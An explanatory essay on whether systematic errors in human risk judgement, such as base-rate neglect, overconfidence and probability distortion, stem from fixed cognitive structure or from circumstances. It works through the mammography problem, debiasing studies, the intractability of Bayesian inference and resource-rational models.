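# Are the limits of human risk judgement inherent or circumstantial?

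## What does it mean for a limit on risk judgement to be inherent?

A risk judgement is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A surgeon makes one when she decides whether a shadow on a scan justifies an operation, and so does a parent who lets a child cycle to school. Since the 1960s psychologists have compared such estimates with the laws of probability and with what later happened, and they have found that different people make the same errors in predictable directions. They disagree about the cause. Some attribute the errors to the structure of human thinking, in which case anyone who relies on people to spot dangers has to plan around them. Others blame low effort, thin knowledge, missing feedback or badly posed questions, which people could in principle correct.

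Good statistics do not remove the need for human judgement about risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observed in *Facts vs. Fears* that there are plentiful records of car accidents, while estimating the risks of alcohol and tobacco takes complicated medical studies. They also observed that even the best figures can only partly determine a policy.

### Bias, noise and capacity

It isn't obvious how a probability can be wrong. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain has not made a mistake if it rains, nor if it stays dry. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) describes two checks that researchers use. One is coherence. A gambler may give any probability to each horse in a race, but his probabilities for all the horses must add up to one. The other is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the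 statements to which a person attaches 70% confidence, 70% should be true. Coherent beliefs can still be badly calibrated, and calibration only shows over many judgements, so researchers can seldom show that a single estimate is wrong. Judgements of severity are even harder to assess, because people can reasonably differ over how bad an outcome would be.

Bias is error that leans the same way across many judgements. Fischhoff recounts in *Prejudices about Bias* (1985) that engineers at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board habitually underestimated how long they would need to bring generating units back into service, and that the Board forecast its available power better once it doubled their figures. Doubling helped because the errors had a consistent direction. It would not correct noise, which is unwanted scatter between judgements that should agree. Ayton and Pascoe report, for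 example, that doctors who read chest X-rays disagree substantially with one another and sometimes with their own previous readings.

A capacity limit is a ceiling on how much a person can hold, attend to or compute in a given time. Someone who hears a twenty-digit number once will not normally be able to repeat it, however keen or honest she is. This is not in itself a bias, but a capacity limit can produce either of the other two kinds of limit. For example, when a doctor can weigh only three of a patient's ten symptoms at once, her judgements will lean one way if she always picks the same three, and will scatter if she picks whichever three come to mind.

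Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, traced many biases to heuristics, simple rules of judgement that use only part of the available information. With the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so flying seems more dangerous in the weeks after a crash. With anchoring, a starting value pulls a later estimate towards it. In one experiment, people spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 before estimating what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, and their estimates shifted towards the random number.

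Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a project for the US Office of Naval Research, gives as a typical result an average confidence of 80% when 65% of answers are right. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons in favour of what one already believes, probably contributes to overconfidence, since a person who never looks for contrary reasons has little cause to doubt.

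### The mammography problem

A standard problem in this field concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The X-ray detects 80% of the cancers and gives a false alarm in 9.6% of the women without cancer. If a woman's X-ray is positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

Take 1,000 women. Ten of them have cancer, and the X-ray picks up eight of those ten. The other 990 are healthy, and 9.6% of them, about 95, get a positive result anyway. So there are about 103 positive results in all, and eight of them belong to women with cancer. Eight out of 103 is a little under 8%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

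P(cancer, given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

In work published in 1982, the physician David Eddy gave a sample of doctors almost the same problem. He used a detection rate of 79.2%, which barely changes the result. Most of the doctors answered about 75%, nearly ten times too high. When he asked about their reasoning, they said they had assumed that the chance of cancer given a positive result was the same as the chance of a positive result given cancer. Both fractions count the same eight women, but the first divides them by the 103 who have a positive result and the second by the ten who have cancer.

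The doctors left out the base rate, which is how common something is before one considers the evidence in the particular case. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3, whoever the patient is. This patient's odds were 1 to 99 before the X-ray, so the result raises them to roughly 1 to 12. The doctors answered as if cancer were far more common than it is. In a clinic where three patients in ten have it, the same X-ray result would mean a 78% chance of cancer, and their answer would have been about right.

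In problems like this, where the harm is rare and the evidence is striking, people usually overestimate the risk. But they sometimes underreact to evidence. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues showed people coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and asked how sure they were which bag the chips came from. One bag held 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other held 30 red and 70 blue. People revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, an error that researchers called conservatism. Any theory that the mind has one fixed fault in handling evidence must explain both results.

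### Four readings of "inherent"

Eddy's finding alone doesn't show why the doctors made the error. They may have answered carelessly. They may never have learned Bayes' theorem, or never have seen a count of how many of their own patients who tested positive turned out to be healthy. Percentages may have confused them. Or the calculation may be too hard for anyone to do in a consultation. People who call an error like this inherent are ruling out one or more of these explanations, often without saying which.

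In the weakest sense, a limit on risk judgement is inherent if people keep making the error even when they care about the answer and take their time. An error can meet this standard simply because people have not learned the right rule. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) point out in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that deliberate thought can correct a faulty intuition only in someone who has at least a rough grasp of that rule. A child who has never learned long division will fail at it even for a large prize, but this does not show that long division is beyond the human mind.

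A more demanding reading is that the error survives expertise and feedback. This is a claim about how far people can improve, and many practitioners reject it outright, at least for calibration. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. This reading is hard to test because years in a job don't guarantee useful feedback, partly because hindsight bias interferes with it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that people who have observed an event do not notice how much it has changed their view of the world, so the event looks more likely than it was beforehand. Someone who feels that she saw the event coming therefore thinks she has nothing to learn from it.

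Then there is survival under a change of presentation. This concerns the question as much as the person. One could give Eddy's doctors natural frequencies, that is, counts of cases (8 of 10 women) in place of percentages, and see whether the error remains. If it went away, the doctors would have shown that they can take a base rate into account. They would not have shown that they do so at work, where the information arrives in whatever form the laboratory uses. (Some psychologists go further and deny that answers to the original wording were errors in the first place, which is a separate dispute.)

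On the remaining reading, a limit is inherent if it would affect any judge with finite time, memory and computing power, human or not. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of this idea in 1957, in a passage that Fischhoff reprints. He wrote that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it faces. A finite judge has to take shortcuts, and any shortcut will fail in some cases. It may still be resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of the limited time, memory and computation available. No experiment with pay or training could settle a claim like this, because it rests on an argument about what can be computed and with what resources. The argument is also easy to overextend. Every finite memory has some limit, but that doesn't explain why human memory has the limit it does. And the mammography problem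 can be solved in a minute with a pencil, so being finite doesn't by itself explain why Eddy's doctors failed to solve it.

A limit can be inherent in one sense and not in another, and sometimes a single experiment shows that two limits are separate. Perceptronics describes a study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academic experts on confidence judgements, fifteen people who had trained in probability assessment a year earlier, and twelve people without training. The untrained group was overconfident on all but the easiest questions. The academic experts, who knew the literature on overconfidence, were on average slightly less confident than they were accurate. Yet they were no better than the untrained group at telling the questions they knew from the questions they didn't. As people's confidence rises from 50% to 100%, their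 accuracy usually rises only from 50% to about 80%. The experts had lowered all their confidence ratings, but their accuracy rose just as slowly with their confidence.

The eight experts were not overconfident on average, but they still showed the underlying insensitivity. Eight is a small group, and their expertise was knowledge of other people's mistakes rather than long practice with their own, so something stronger might reduce the insensitivity. Still, a simple yes or no to whether "the bias" was inherent would have been misleading.

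A structural limit on risk judgement is a bias or capacity limit that remains when a person tries hard, knows the subject and has practised. A circumstantial limit disappears when motive, knowledge, practice or the presentation of the problem changes. An error that resists effort, knowledge and practice but disappears when somebody rewords the question fits both definitions. Saying which change removes such an error is more useful than classifying it, because the practical consequences differ. For example, an employer can train staff once, but somebody has to reword the questions every time.

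### How biases came to look inherent

Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics were quite useful in general, and they compared the failures of heuristics to errors in judging distance by eye. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. The rule works because distant things do look blurrier, but it makes a hill seem too close on a clear day and too far away in haze. People are mostly unaware that they use the rule, and they cannot switch it off, so a sharp hilltop still looks near even to someone who knows about the effect. But a climber can learn to recognise a clear day and allow for it before she sets out. Tversky and Kahneman believed that the same holds for likelihood. On their account, the impression is inherent, but people can learn to correct the judgement they base on it.

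In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiment on base rates, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely it was that each sketch described an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, the first group's odds for a given sketch should have been about 5.4 times the second's, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Without a sketch, people used the proportions correctly and said 70% or 30%. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession (a man of thirty, married, able, well liked), they said 50% regardless of the proportions. They could evidently use a base rate, but they ignored it once they had a description. This fits a rule of thumb triggered by the description better than it fits a missing faculty.

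Their other findings seemed more pessimistic. Experienced research psychologists with statistical training trusted small samples too much and greatly overestimated how often their results would replicate. Even so, Fischhoff, who worked in this tradition, wrote in 1985 that his colleagues saw nothing fundamental in human psychology, apart from limited processing capacity, that stops people from acquiring the skills of good judgement. He mostly blamed people's circumstances, because hardly anyone is trained in judgement and life seldom provides the orderly feedback needed to learn it alone.

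A decade later Ayton and Pascoe described a stronger version of the claim. They noted that many writers assume the biases are inherent because they attribute them to the mental processes that produce judgement, rather than to inattention or fatigue. Ayton and Pascoe were quite sceptical of this assumption, and it does contain a gap. If an error comes from the way a process works, anyone who uses that process will make the error, but they may still be able to use a different process or check the output, as the climber does with the hill. To show that the error is inherent in the person, one must also show that no other process is available or that people cannot learn when to switch. Attempts to remove the error might show this, but evidence about where it originates does not.

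### Where the fault lies

Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, gave a rationale for such attempts. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias by changing the person, the task or the procedure. He compared it to destructive testing, in which engineers load a design until it breaks to find out where they can trust it and why it works when it does. Researchers can likewise keep adding conditions that should eliminate a bias, with the difference that eliminating it improves someone's judgement.

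Fischhoff sorted attempts to reduce bias by whether they place the fault in the task, the judge, or the match between the two. Eddy's doctors can illustrate all three, though Fischhoff worked mainly on overconfidence and hindsight bias.

Someone who blames the task may think it unfair, and will then raise the stakes, clarify the instructions, ask fewer questions or offer a better way of answering. Or he may think the doctors misunderstood it, perhaps because they meant something else by "probability" or had a goal of their own, such as never missing a cancer. The remedy is then to show that the supposed bias is a disagreement between the doctors and the experimenter about what the question meant or what the goal was.

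When the judge is at fault, Fischhoff's remedies depend on whether the judge is thought able to improve. For "perfectible individuals", they escalate: warn people that a problem exists, describe it, give them feedback on their own record, and train them at length. For "incorrigible individuals", he listed replacing them with a better procedure, recalibrating their answers, and planning for error. The Electricity Board's doubling was a recalibration, and it worked even though the engineers' own judgements remained as inaccurate as before.

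Fischhoff's third option is to blame neither the doctors nor the problem. The problem is fair and the doctors have the abilities to solve it, but its usual form doesn't prompt them to use those abilities. The remedy is to restructure the problem, for instance by splitting it into parts, rewording it, or making people write down why their first answer might be wrong. Fischhoff also included education from childhood onwards and reliance on subject-matter experts under this option. Perceptronics judged this the most psychologically rich of the attributions, because investigators who adopt it must ask how people think.

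Soll and colleagues later reduced the scheme to two approaches, modifying the person and modifying the environment, and divided the second into two kinds. Some changes to the environment prompt better thinking, as a graph of how savings grow under different contributions might do for an employee choosing a pension plan. Others leave the thinking as it is and reduce the harm it does. For example, a savings plan can take its increases only out of future pay rises, so that nobody sees current spending fall. Changes that only reduce the harm can be excellent policy, but they are not evidence that the bias has gone, and neither is anything on Fischhoff's list for incorrigible individuals.

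### What each test can show

Each kind of intervention tests a particular meaning of "inherent", and a success is normally more informative than a failure. If an error disappears when people are paid for accuracy, it was not inherent in the sense of persisting despite effort. If it remains, the payment may have been too small, or people may have lacked the means to do better. In *Debiasing*, a later survey with the same title as Fischhoff's chapter, Larrick (2004) cautions more generally that incentives do little for people who lack the necessary skills.

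Successes also need careful interpretation, because a bias can shrink without anybody judging better. Fischhoff's example is the scoring rule, the theoretically correct way to reward honest confidence judgements, which is a pay formula under which a person expects to earn most by stating exactly what she believes. People who work with one mainly learn that very high confidence earns little extra, so they lower their numbers across the board. This reduces their overconfidence, but their sense of what they know may be no sharper. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected that the few procedures that had worked against overconfidence might likewise only have hinted to people how to change their answers.

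Restructuring a task can seem to reveal an understanding that people may not have, and Fischhoff acknowledged having been misled in this way. In 1979 he, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to imagine how they would have answered if a neglected figure, such as a base rate or a sample size, had been different. People became much more sensitive to the figure, and the three researchers believed that they had tapped an existing understanding. Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel then tried the same prompt on information that people had been right to ignore, and people became sensitive to that too. The prompt had most likely led people to abandon their usual answer without teaching them which information deserved weight. A fair test therefore has to include cases in which the usual answer was correct.

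When people use tools, it is hard to say whose judgement is being measured. A formula can combine probabilities without error, but the inputs still depend on somebody's judgement and carry its biases, as Ayton and Pascoe remark of decision analysis, a method that breaks a choice into parts and recombines them by rule.

| Intervention | If the error disappears | If the error remains | A confound |
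|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy | People could judge well and were not trying hard enough; the error does not survive effort | Effort of that amount is not enough | People may not know the rule that extra effort would have to apply |
| Reframing the problem | The usual wording failed to call up an ability that people have | The error survives that wording, though another might remove it | The new wording may only unsettle the habitual answer, right or wrong |
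| Practice with feedback | The error persisted for lack of feedback | The error resists experience of that kind and length | People may learn to shift all their answers one way without telling cases apart any better |
| Training in rules or methods | People lacked a rule that they were able to learn | Knowing the rule does not change the judgement, or the course was too short | Trainees may recognise a test problem and miss the same problem at work |
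| Tools and decision aids | Person and tool together escape the limit, which may still hold for the person alone | The tool is poor, or people feed it biased estimates or ignore its output | The tool may be doing the judging, with no change in the person |

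## Why might the errors follow from how minds work?

The case for structural limits starts from facts about computation. In outline it runs:

1. Memory, attention and time are finite.
2. Working out exact probabilities is intractable in general.
3. So any finite judge has to approximate.
4. Approximation produces systematic error.
5. Effort and expertise do not change the kind of approximation a person uses.

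Someone who accepts all five steps should expect biases to be structural.

The argument starts with Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes it as the idea that a decision can be rational only relative to an environment and to a person's limited cognitive resources. Simon's concept replaced economists' model of a decision-maker who weighs every option and picks the best. A house buyer who follows his best-known rule, satisficing, decides what would be good enough and takes the first house that meets that standard. She may miss a better one, but she doesn't have to view every house on the market.

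Nobody disputes that memory, attention and time are finite. The claim about intractability rests on theorems, and they are narrower than people often assume.

### What "intractable" means

The theorems concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those it directly affects, together with tables showing how likely each quantity's values are, given the values of its direct causes. A network for a chemical plant might have arrows from "valve corroded" and "pressure high" to "leak". Inference means calculating the probabilities of the unobserved quantities from the values of the observed ones.

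The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of every combination of the unknowns. Thirty yes-or-no unknowns have about a billion combinations, which a computer checking a billion a second would get through in about a second. With sixty unknowns, the same computer would take more than 36 years.

Cleverer methods exist, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. The proof, which Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions. In the network, a fair coin decides each answer, and one more variable is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The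 probability that this variable is true is the number of solutions divided by the number of combinations, so it is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore tell quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that bigger computers hardly help. In *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, Suermondt and Cooper (1991) give the worst-case time for exact inference as exponential in the size of the network. They add that nobody has proved that all NP-hard problems take exponential time, although most computer scientists believe they do. Because the result concerns the worst case, many particular networks may be easy.

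In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of no more than 50 percentage points, and according to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, guaranteeing a smaller error is NP-hard. Methods that use random numbers and occasionally fail do not avoid the problem either, under assumptions that Huggins says there is good reason to believe.

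*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that when exact inference is too hard, psychologists cannot explain how people manage just by saying that they approximate. One example is finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, as a doctor does when she looks for the combination of diseases that best fits the symptoms. Finding the best explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. So if people do approximate, they cannot come close every time. They must be using fast methods that do well on some problems but may fail badly on others.

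The easy problems are more common than the theorems might suggest. Suermondt and Cooper show that the work grows only in proportion to the number of quantities in a network if no two quantities are connected by more than one path and each has only a few direct causes and effects. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) gives a more general condition for exact calculation. The network must have low treewidth, which roughly means that it is fairly close to a branching tree, and each quantity must have few possible values.

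Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness of approximation to networks that contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. But Huggins points out that rare events don't make approximation hard if their probabilities vary only moderately with the circumstances, as when the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 in good weather and 1 in 20,000 in bad weather. The hard networks contain quantities that are close to deterministic, as in a plant with many interlocks, each of which makes some event almost impossible when it works and almost certain when it fails.

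The mammography problem has two quantities and one arrow, which is about as easy as a network can be. Intractability at most explains such errors indirectly, because people need general-purpose shortcuts for hard problems and might then use them on problems that don't require them. It implies that people will make some errors, but explaining the particular errors psychologists have found requires an account of which shortcuts people use. Three proposals are specific enough to yield predictions.

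### Keeping several variables in mind

Working memory is where a person holds and manipulates information for a few moments. The psychologist Nelson Cowan puts its limit for adults at three to five chunks, where a chunk is anything the person has learned to treat as a unit. In one experiment, Cowan and a colleague had people repeat the word "the" throughout to stop them from rehearsing a list. Participants remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs they had learned to link, so those who had learned pairs remembered twice as many words. An experienced nurse may likewise see low blood pressure, a racing pulse and cold skin as one thing, shock, and have room left to think about its cause.

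Packing things together helps much less when every variable changes the meaning of the others. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and colleagues, tested this with bar graphs of interactions between two-valued variables. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a drug is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself depends on a third variable, and so on. The team chose interactions because readers have to consider all the variables together and can't easily split the task into parts. To keep the amount of material constant, they compared, for example, a pair of three-way interactions with a single four-way one. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

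According to Halford, in a University of Queensland announcement (2005), a four-way interaction requires people to represent relations between relations between relations between pairs. Participants' confidence fell along with their performance, so they seem to have noticed that they were struggling, which makes this limit less dangerous than one that nobody notices.

A limit on how many variables a person can consider at once can distort individual risk judgements without biasing them on average. Suppose two drugs together harm half of the patients with weak kidneys who take a high dose, and none who take a low dose. One in five patients with weak kidneys takes the high dose. A doctor who can keep track of the two drugs and the kidneys, but not also the dose, estimates the risk at 10% for everyone with weak kidneys. Her estimate is calibrated, because 10% of these patients are harmed. But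 it is wrong for every patient, because it is 10 percentage points too high for those on the low dose and 40 points too low for those on the high dose.

She could also write out a table with a row for each combination and look up the answer. The experiment with the graphs is good evidence of a limit on how much people can relate in their heads, and motivation probably wouldn't remove that limit. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, where doctors have charts, colleagues and software that warns of dangerous combinations.

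### Judging from a few imagined cases

Someone who wonders whether her cellar will flood this winter may recall some past winters, imagine a few future ones, and see how often the water comes in. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues have modelled judgement this way, with the mind drawing a small number of samples from what it knows. Statisticians sample for much the same reason, to avoid adding up every combination, but a computer may draw a million samples while a person draws perhaps a handful.

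Consider an event with a probability of 1%, and a person who draws twenty samples. The chance that none of them contains the event is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

So 82% of the time she finds no instance, and if she reports the proportion in her sample, she says the risk is zero. About 17% of the time she finds exactly one instance and says 5%, which is five times too high. With twenty samples, she can never say 1%. Across many such people the average estimate is right, so strictly speaking this is noise, not bias. But the noise is skewed, and a committee that decided by majority vote would nearly always treat the event as impossible. A person would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding the event at least once.

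The error can also go the other way. Suppose that she knows that twenty cases are thin evidence, and that before drawing them she thought every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Bayes' theorem then tells her to add one to the number of instances and two to the number of samples:

estimate = (instances + 1) / (samples + 2)

If she finds no instances in twenty samples, she now answers 1/22, or 4.5%, and if she finds one, she answers 9%, so even her lowest possible answer is an overestimate. Twenty samples of the same event can therefore lead her either to neglect the risk or to be alarmed by it, depending on how she uses them.

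She may also draw the wrong cases. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued that a mind with time for only a few samples should draw extreme outcomes more often than they happen, because those outcomes matter most to the decision. In a simplified version of their rule, each outcome's share of the samples is proportional to its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of losing £1,000 and a 99% chance of losing £1. The large loss has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the small one has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the large loss makes up 91% of the samples. This does no harm if she corrects for the oversampling when she values the gamble. But if she judges the probability of the large loss by how often it came to mind, she will greatly exaggerate it. This is the availability heuristic again, with an explanation of why disasters come to mind so readily.

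Researchers can't observe people drawing these samples, so they infer the samples' number and type from people's answers. This leaves them a good deal of freedom to fit the model to whatever people say.

### A compressed scale

On another account, people have the right information and represent it on a scale that squeezes it. The scale uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds, Lo(p), are the logarithm of the odds. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar patterns of distortion across a wide variety of tasks, including choices between risky options, perception and movement. They described the distortion as a straight line on the log-odds scale, a formula that *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people estimate probabilities from samples, also uses:

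Lo(judged) = γ × Lo(true) + (1 − γ) × Lo(p₀)

The slope, γ, measures how much of each difference in risk is preserved in people's estimates. A slope of 1 means no distortion, and a lower slope means more compression. The crossover, p₀, is the probability at which people's estimates are correct. When the slope is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below the crossover and underestimate those above it.

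Take a slope of 0.6 and a crossover of 0.4, purely as an illustration, and a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Its log-odds are ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.91, and those of the crossover are ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. So

Lo(judged) = 0.6 × (−6.91) + 0.4 × (−0.41) ≈ −4.31

Converted back to a probability, this is 1.3%, or about 1 in 75. The same line gives these values elsewhere:

| True probability | Judged probability |
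|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 75 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 |
| 40% | 40% |
| 99% | 93% |

People judge a tenfold difference between small risks as only about fourfold. A regulator who judged risks this way would worry too much about almost every rare hazard and see too little difference between them. She would also underestimate high probabilities, so she would trust a 99% reliable safeguard less than it deserved.

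*Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* suggests why a brain might compress the range of frequencies it judges. The frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude, but neurons can respond only over a limited range. Vision has the same problem, since full daylight is a billion times brighter than starlight, and it adapts to the surrounding light. An illuminated sign that dazzles at night looks dim by day. If judgements of frequency adapt in the same way, people become more sensitive to the differences around them, but the same frequency may look larger or smaller as the context changes.

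The distortion appears when people estimate probabilities as well as when they choose between gambles, where dislike of risk could affect their choices. In *Dissecting Bayes*, people saw a sample of 5 or 30 points and estimated the probability of various intervals, and they overestimated the small and medium ones. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, 22 people watched a changing display and reported the relative frequency it showed last. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. These exceptions make it harder to regard the slope of the distortion as a fixed property of the human mind.

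A straight line on a log-odds plot describes the errors but doesn't explain them. In *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, Zhang's group added the assumptions that the internal scale has limits, beyond which all values look alike, and that people correct for their own uncertainty by pulling values towards a standard anchor. In this model, people pull a value further when they are less certain of it.

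Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, go further and derive the distortion from noise. Their work is part of recent research on cognitive imprecision, the idea that people hold even plainly stated quantities only roughly in mind. In their model, the brain turns a probability into a noisy signal, combines the signal with its prior expectations about which probabilities are common, and takes the average of the values that could have produced the signal. If the signal points to 1%, noise of the same size could have produced it from a true value of 3% or a third of a per cent, because both are about equally far from 1% on a log-odds scale. The average of those two values is about 1.7%, so the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is above 1%.

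For small amounts of noise and no prior preference for any probability, Tong and colleagues give the average error as approximately

2σ² × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)

where σ measures the noise. The error is positive below 50% and negative above it, and it vanishes at 0, 50% and 100%. With σ = 0.5, a true probability of 10% comes out at about 13.6% on average. The same noise turns 1 in 1,000 into only about 1.5 in 1,000, though. To reach 1 in 75, people would need far more noise than this approximation allows, or strong expectations that probabilities are usually higher.

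The group compared five types of model on several sets of data, including one in which 86 people judged the percentage of dots of a given colour. Models in which the brain represents all probabilities with equal precision could not reproduce the usual curve. Fitting the data required greater precision near 0 and 100%. The bounded log-odds model got the scatter of people's answers wrong. The group's own model could also account for how people's answers adapted in an experiment where the true values clustered around two points.

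If this account is right, the noise is the capacity limit and the bias is a sensible response to it. A judge who dropped the bias but kept the noise would make larger errors on average. Lecturing people about their distorted sense of probability would then be the wrong remedy, and a clearer signal would be a better one. The adaptation also means that the distortion depends partly on what people have recently seen, so at least some of it is circumstantial.

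### Errors that are worth their cost

Resource-rational analysis generalises this idea. It asks which rule of judgement would be worth using once one counts the cost of using it. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) sets out a formula by Lieder and Griffiths, which in words is:

value of a heuristic = expected benefit of its results − expected cost of the time and mental effort it takes

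The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest value, in a given environment, among those that the person's brain can carry out.

Suppose someone has to choose the safer of two routes, and each case she imagines points to the safer one 70% of the time. If she follows the majority of her imagined cases, she chooses correctly 70% of the time with one case, 78% with three and 84% with five. Each case costs her 50p worth of time. When the right choice is worth £10, she should stop after one case, because two more would cost £1 and add only 84p of expected benefit. When the right choice is worth £100, she should imagine fifteen. Stopping after one case is therefore rational when the right choice is worth £10, even though she will be wrong 30% of the time.

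*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses this way of thinking to explain why psychologists find people error-prone while computer scientists admire how efficiently people solve an enormous range of problems. Limited resources force people to use shortcuts that lead to errors, but have also made them very good at deciding where to direct their effort. The approach is still developing. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for problems in which a decision-maker chooses how much to think over time, and thinking uses up resources.

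In 1981 the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth objected to cost-benefit explanations of error in general, because they are unfalsifiable. A theorist can explain any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. However harmful the mistake looks, the theorist can suppose that the effort of thinking would have outweighed the harm.

The resource-rational reply is to specify first how much time and effort each imagined case takes, then predict how the errors will change. In the example with the two routes, raising the prize tenfold should raise the number of imagined cases from one to fifteen and reduce the errors from 30% to 5%. If the errors don't fall, either the model or the assumed time and effort per case is wrong. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested a similar prediction for anchoring, that people should move further from the starting value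 when the penalty for mistakes is larger, and less far when the penalty for taking time is larger. They reported both effects.

This answers Einhorn and Hogarth's objection when researchers measure or set the costs independently. It helps little when they infer the costs, and the list of heuristics a brain can carry out, from the behaviour they want to explain. The work on noisy probabilities falls somewhere in between. Tong and colleagues infer both the precision of the signal and participants' prior expectations from participants' answers, so the model can fit many curves. But the same quantities must also predict how much the answers scatter, and a wrong model can fail that test.

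A trade-off may also be out of date. A rule that made good use of a person's time in the environment where she acquired it may work poorly for reading a radiation report. So even a successful resource-rational explanation does not show that people should leave the error uncorrected.

### Does approximation have to mislead?

A rule can be biased and still be the most accurate one available. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made this case in 2009, drawing on a standard result in statistics:

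expected squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is how much a rule's predictions change depending on which sample it was learned from. A complicated rule fits its sample closely, so its variance is high when the sample is small. A simple rule that ignores some of the information may err consistently in one direction and still predict new cases better.

An inspector might have to estimate how often a new supplier's deliveries contain a dangerous fault. Suppose the true rate is 6% and the industry average is 4%. If she relies on the supplier's own record of ten deliveries, she will be right on average, but her typical error will be about 7.5 percentage points, and more than half the time she will have seen no faults at all. If she ignores the record and assumes the industry average, her estimate will always be 2 points too low. The biased rule is much better here, and stays better until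 she has seen about 140 deliveries. But if this supplier's true rate were 40%, the industry average would be 36 points too low, and ten deliveries would be a far better guide. How well the simple rule works depends on how much suppliers differ and how many deliveries she sees. Gigerenzer and others call this dependence on the environment ecological rationality.

So approximation may well produce systematic error, as the structural argument claims, without making people worse judges than if they tried to use everything they knew.

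The claim that effort and expertise leave the approximation unchanged has to be tested by experiment, because no theorem applies to it. The mechanisms suggest that it is only partly true. With effort, people might imagine more cases, though someone who imagines forty instead of twenty still has a 67% chance of missing a 1% event. Expertise can make chunks larger. People can also sometimes switch methods, by working on paper or restating a problem in natural frequencies. For the structural argument to hold, all of these would have to fail or be unavailable at the moment of judgement.

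Even if they did fail, it would follow only that some errors are unavoidable, and the familiar ones might not be among them. The intractability theorems would also hold for a species that gave too much weight to base rates and too little to vivid descriptions. Only the more specific mechanisms predict particular biases, and their predictions sometimes conflict. For a 1% risk, someone who counts instances in twenty imagined cases will usually answer zero, while someone who follows the log-odds line above will answer about 5%. Perhaps the first mechanism applies to people who have to recall cases and the second to people who read a figure in a leaflet. But a theorist who picks the mechanism only after seeing the answer can explain either result, so Einhorn and Hogarth's complaint fully applies to him.

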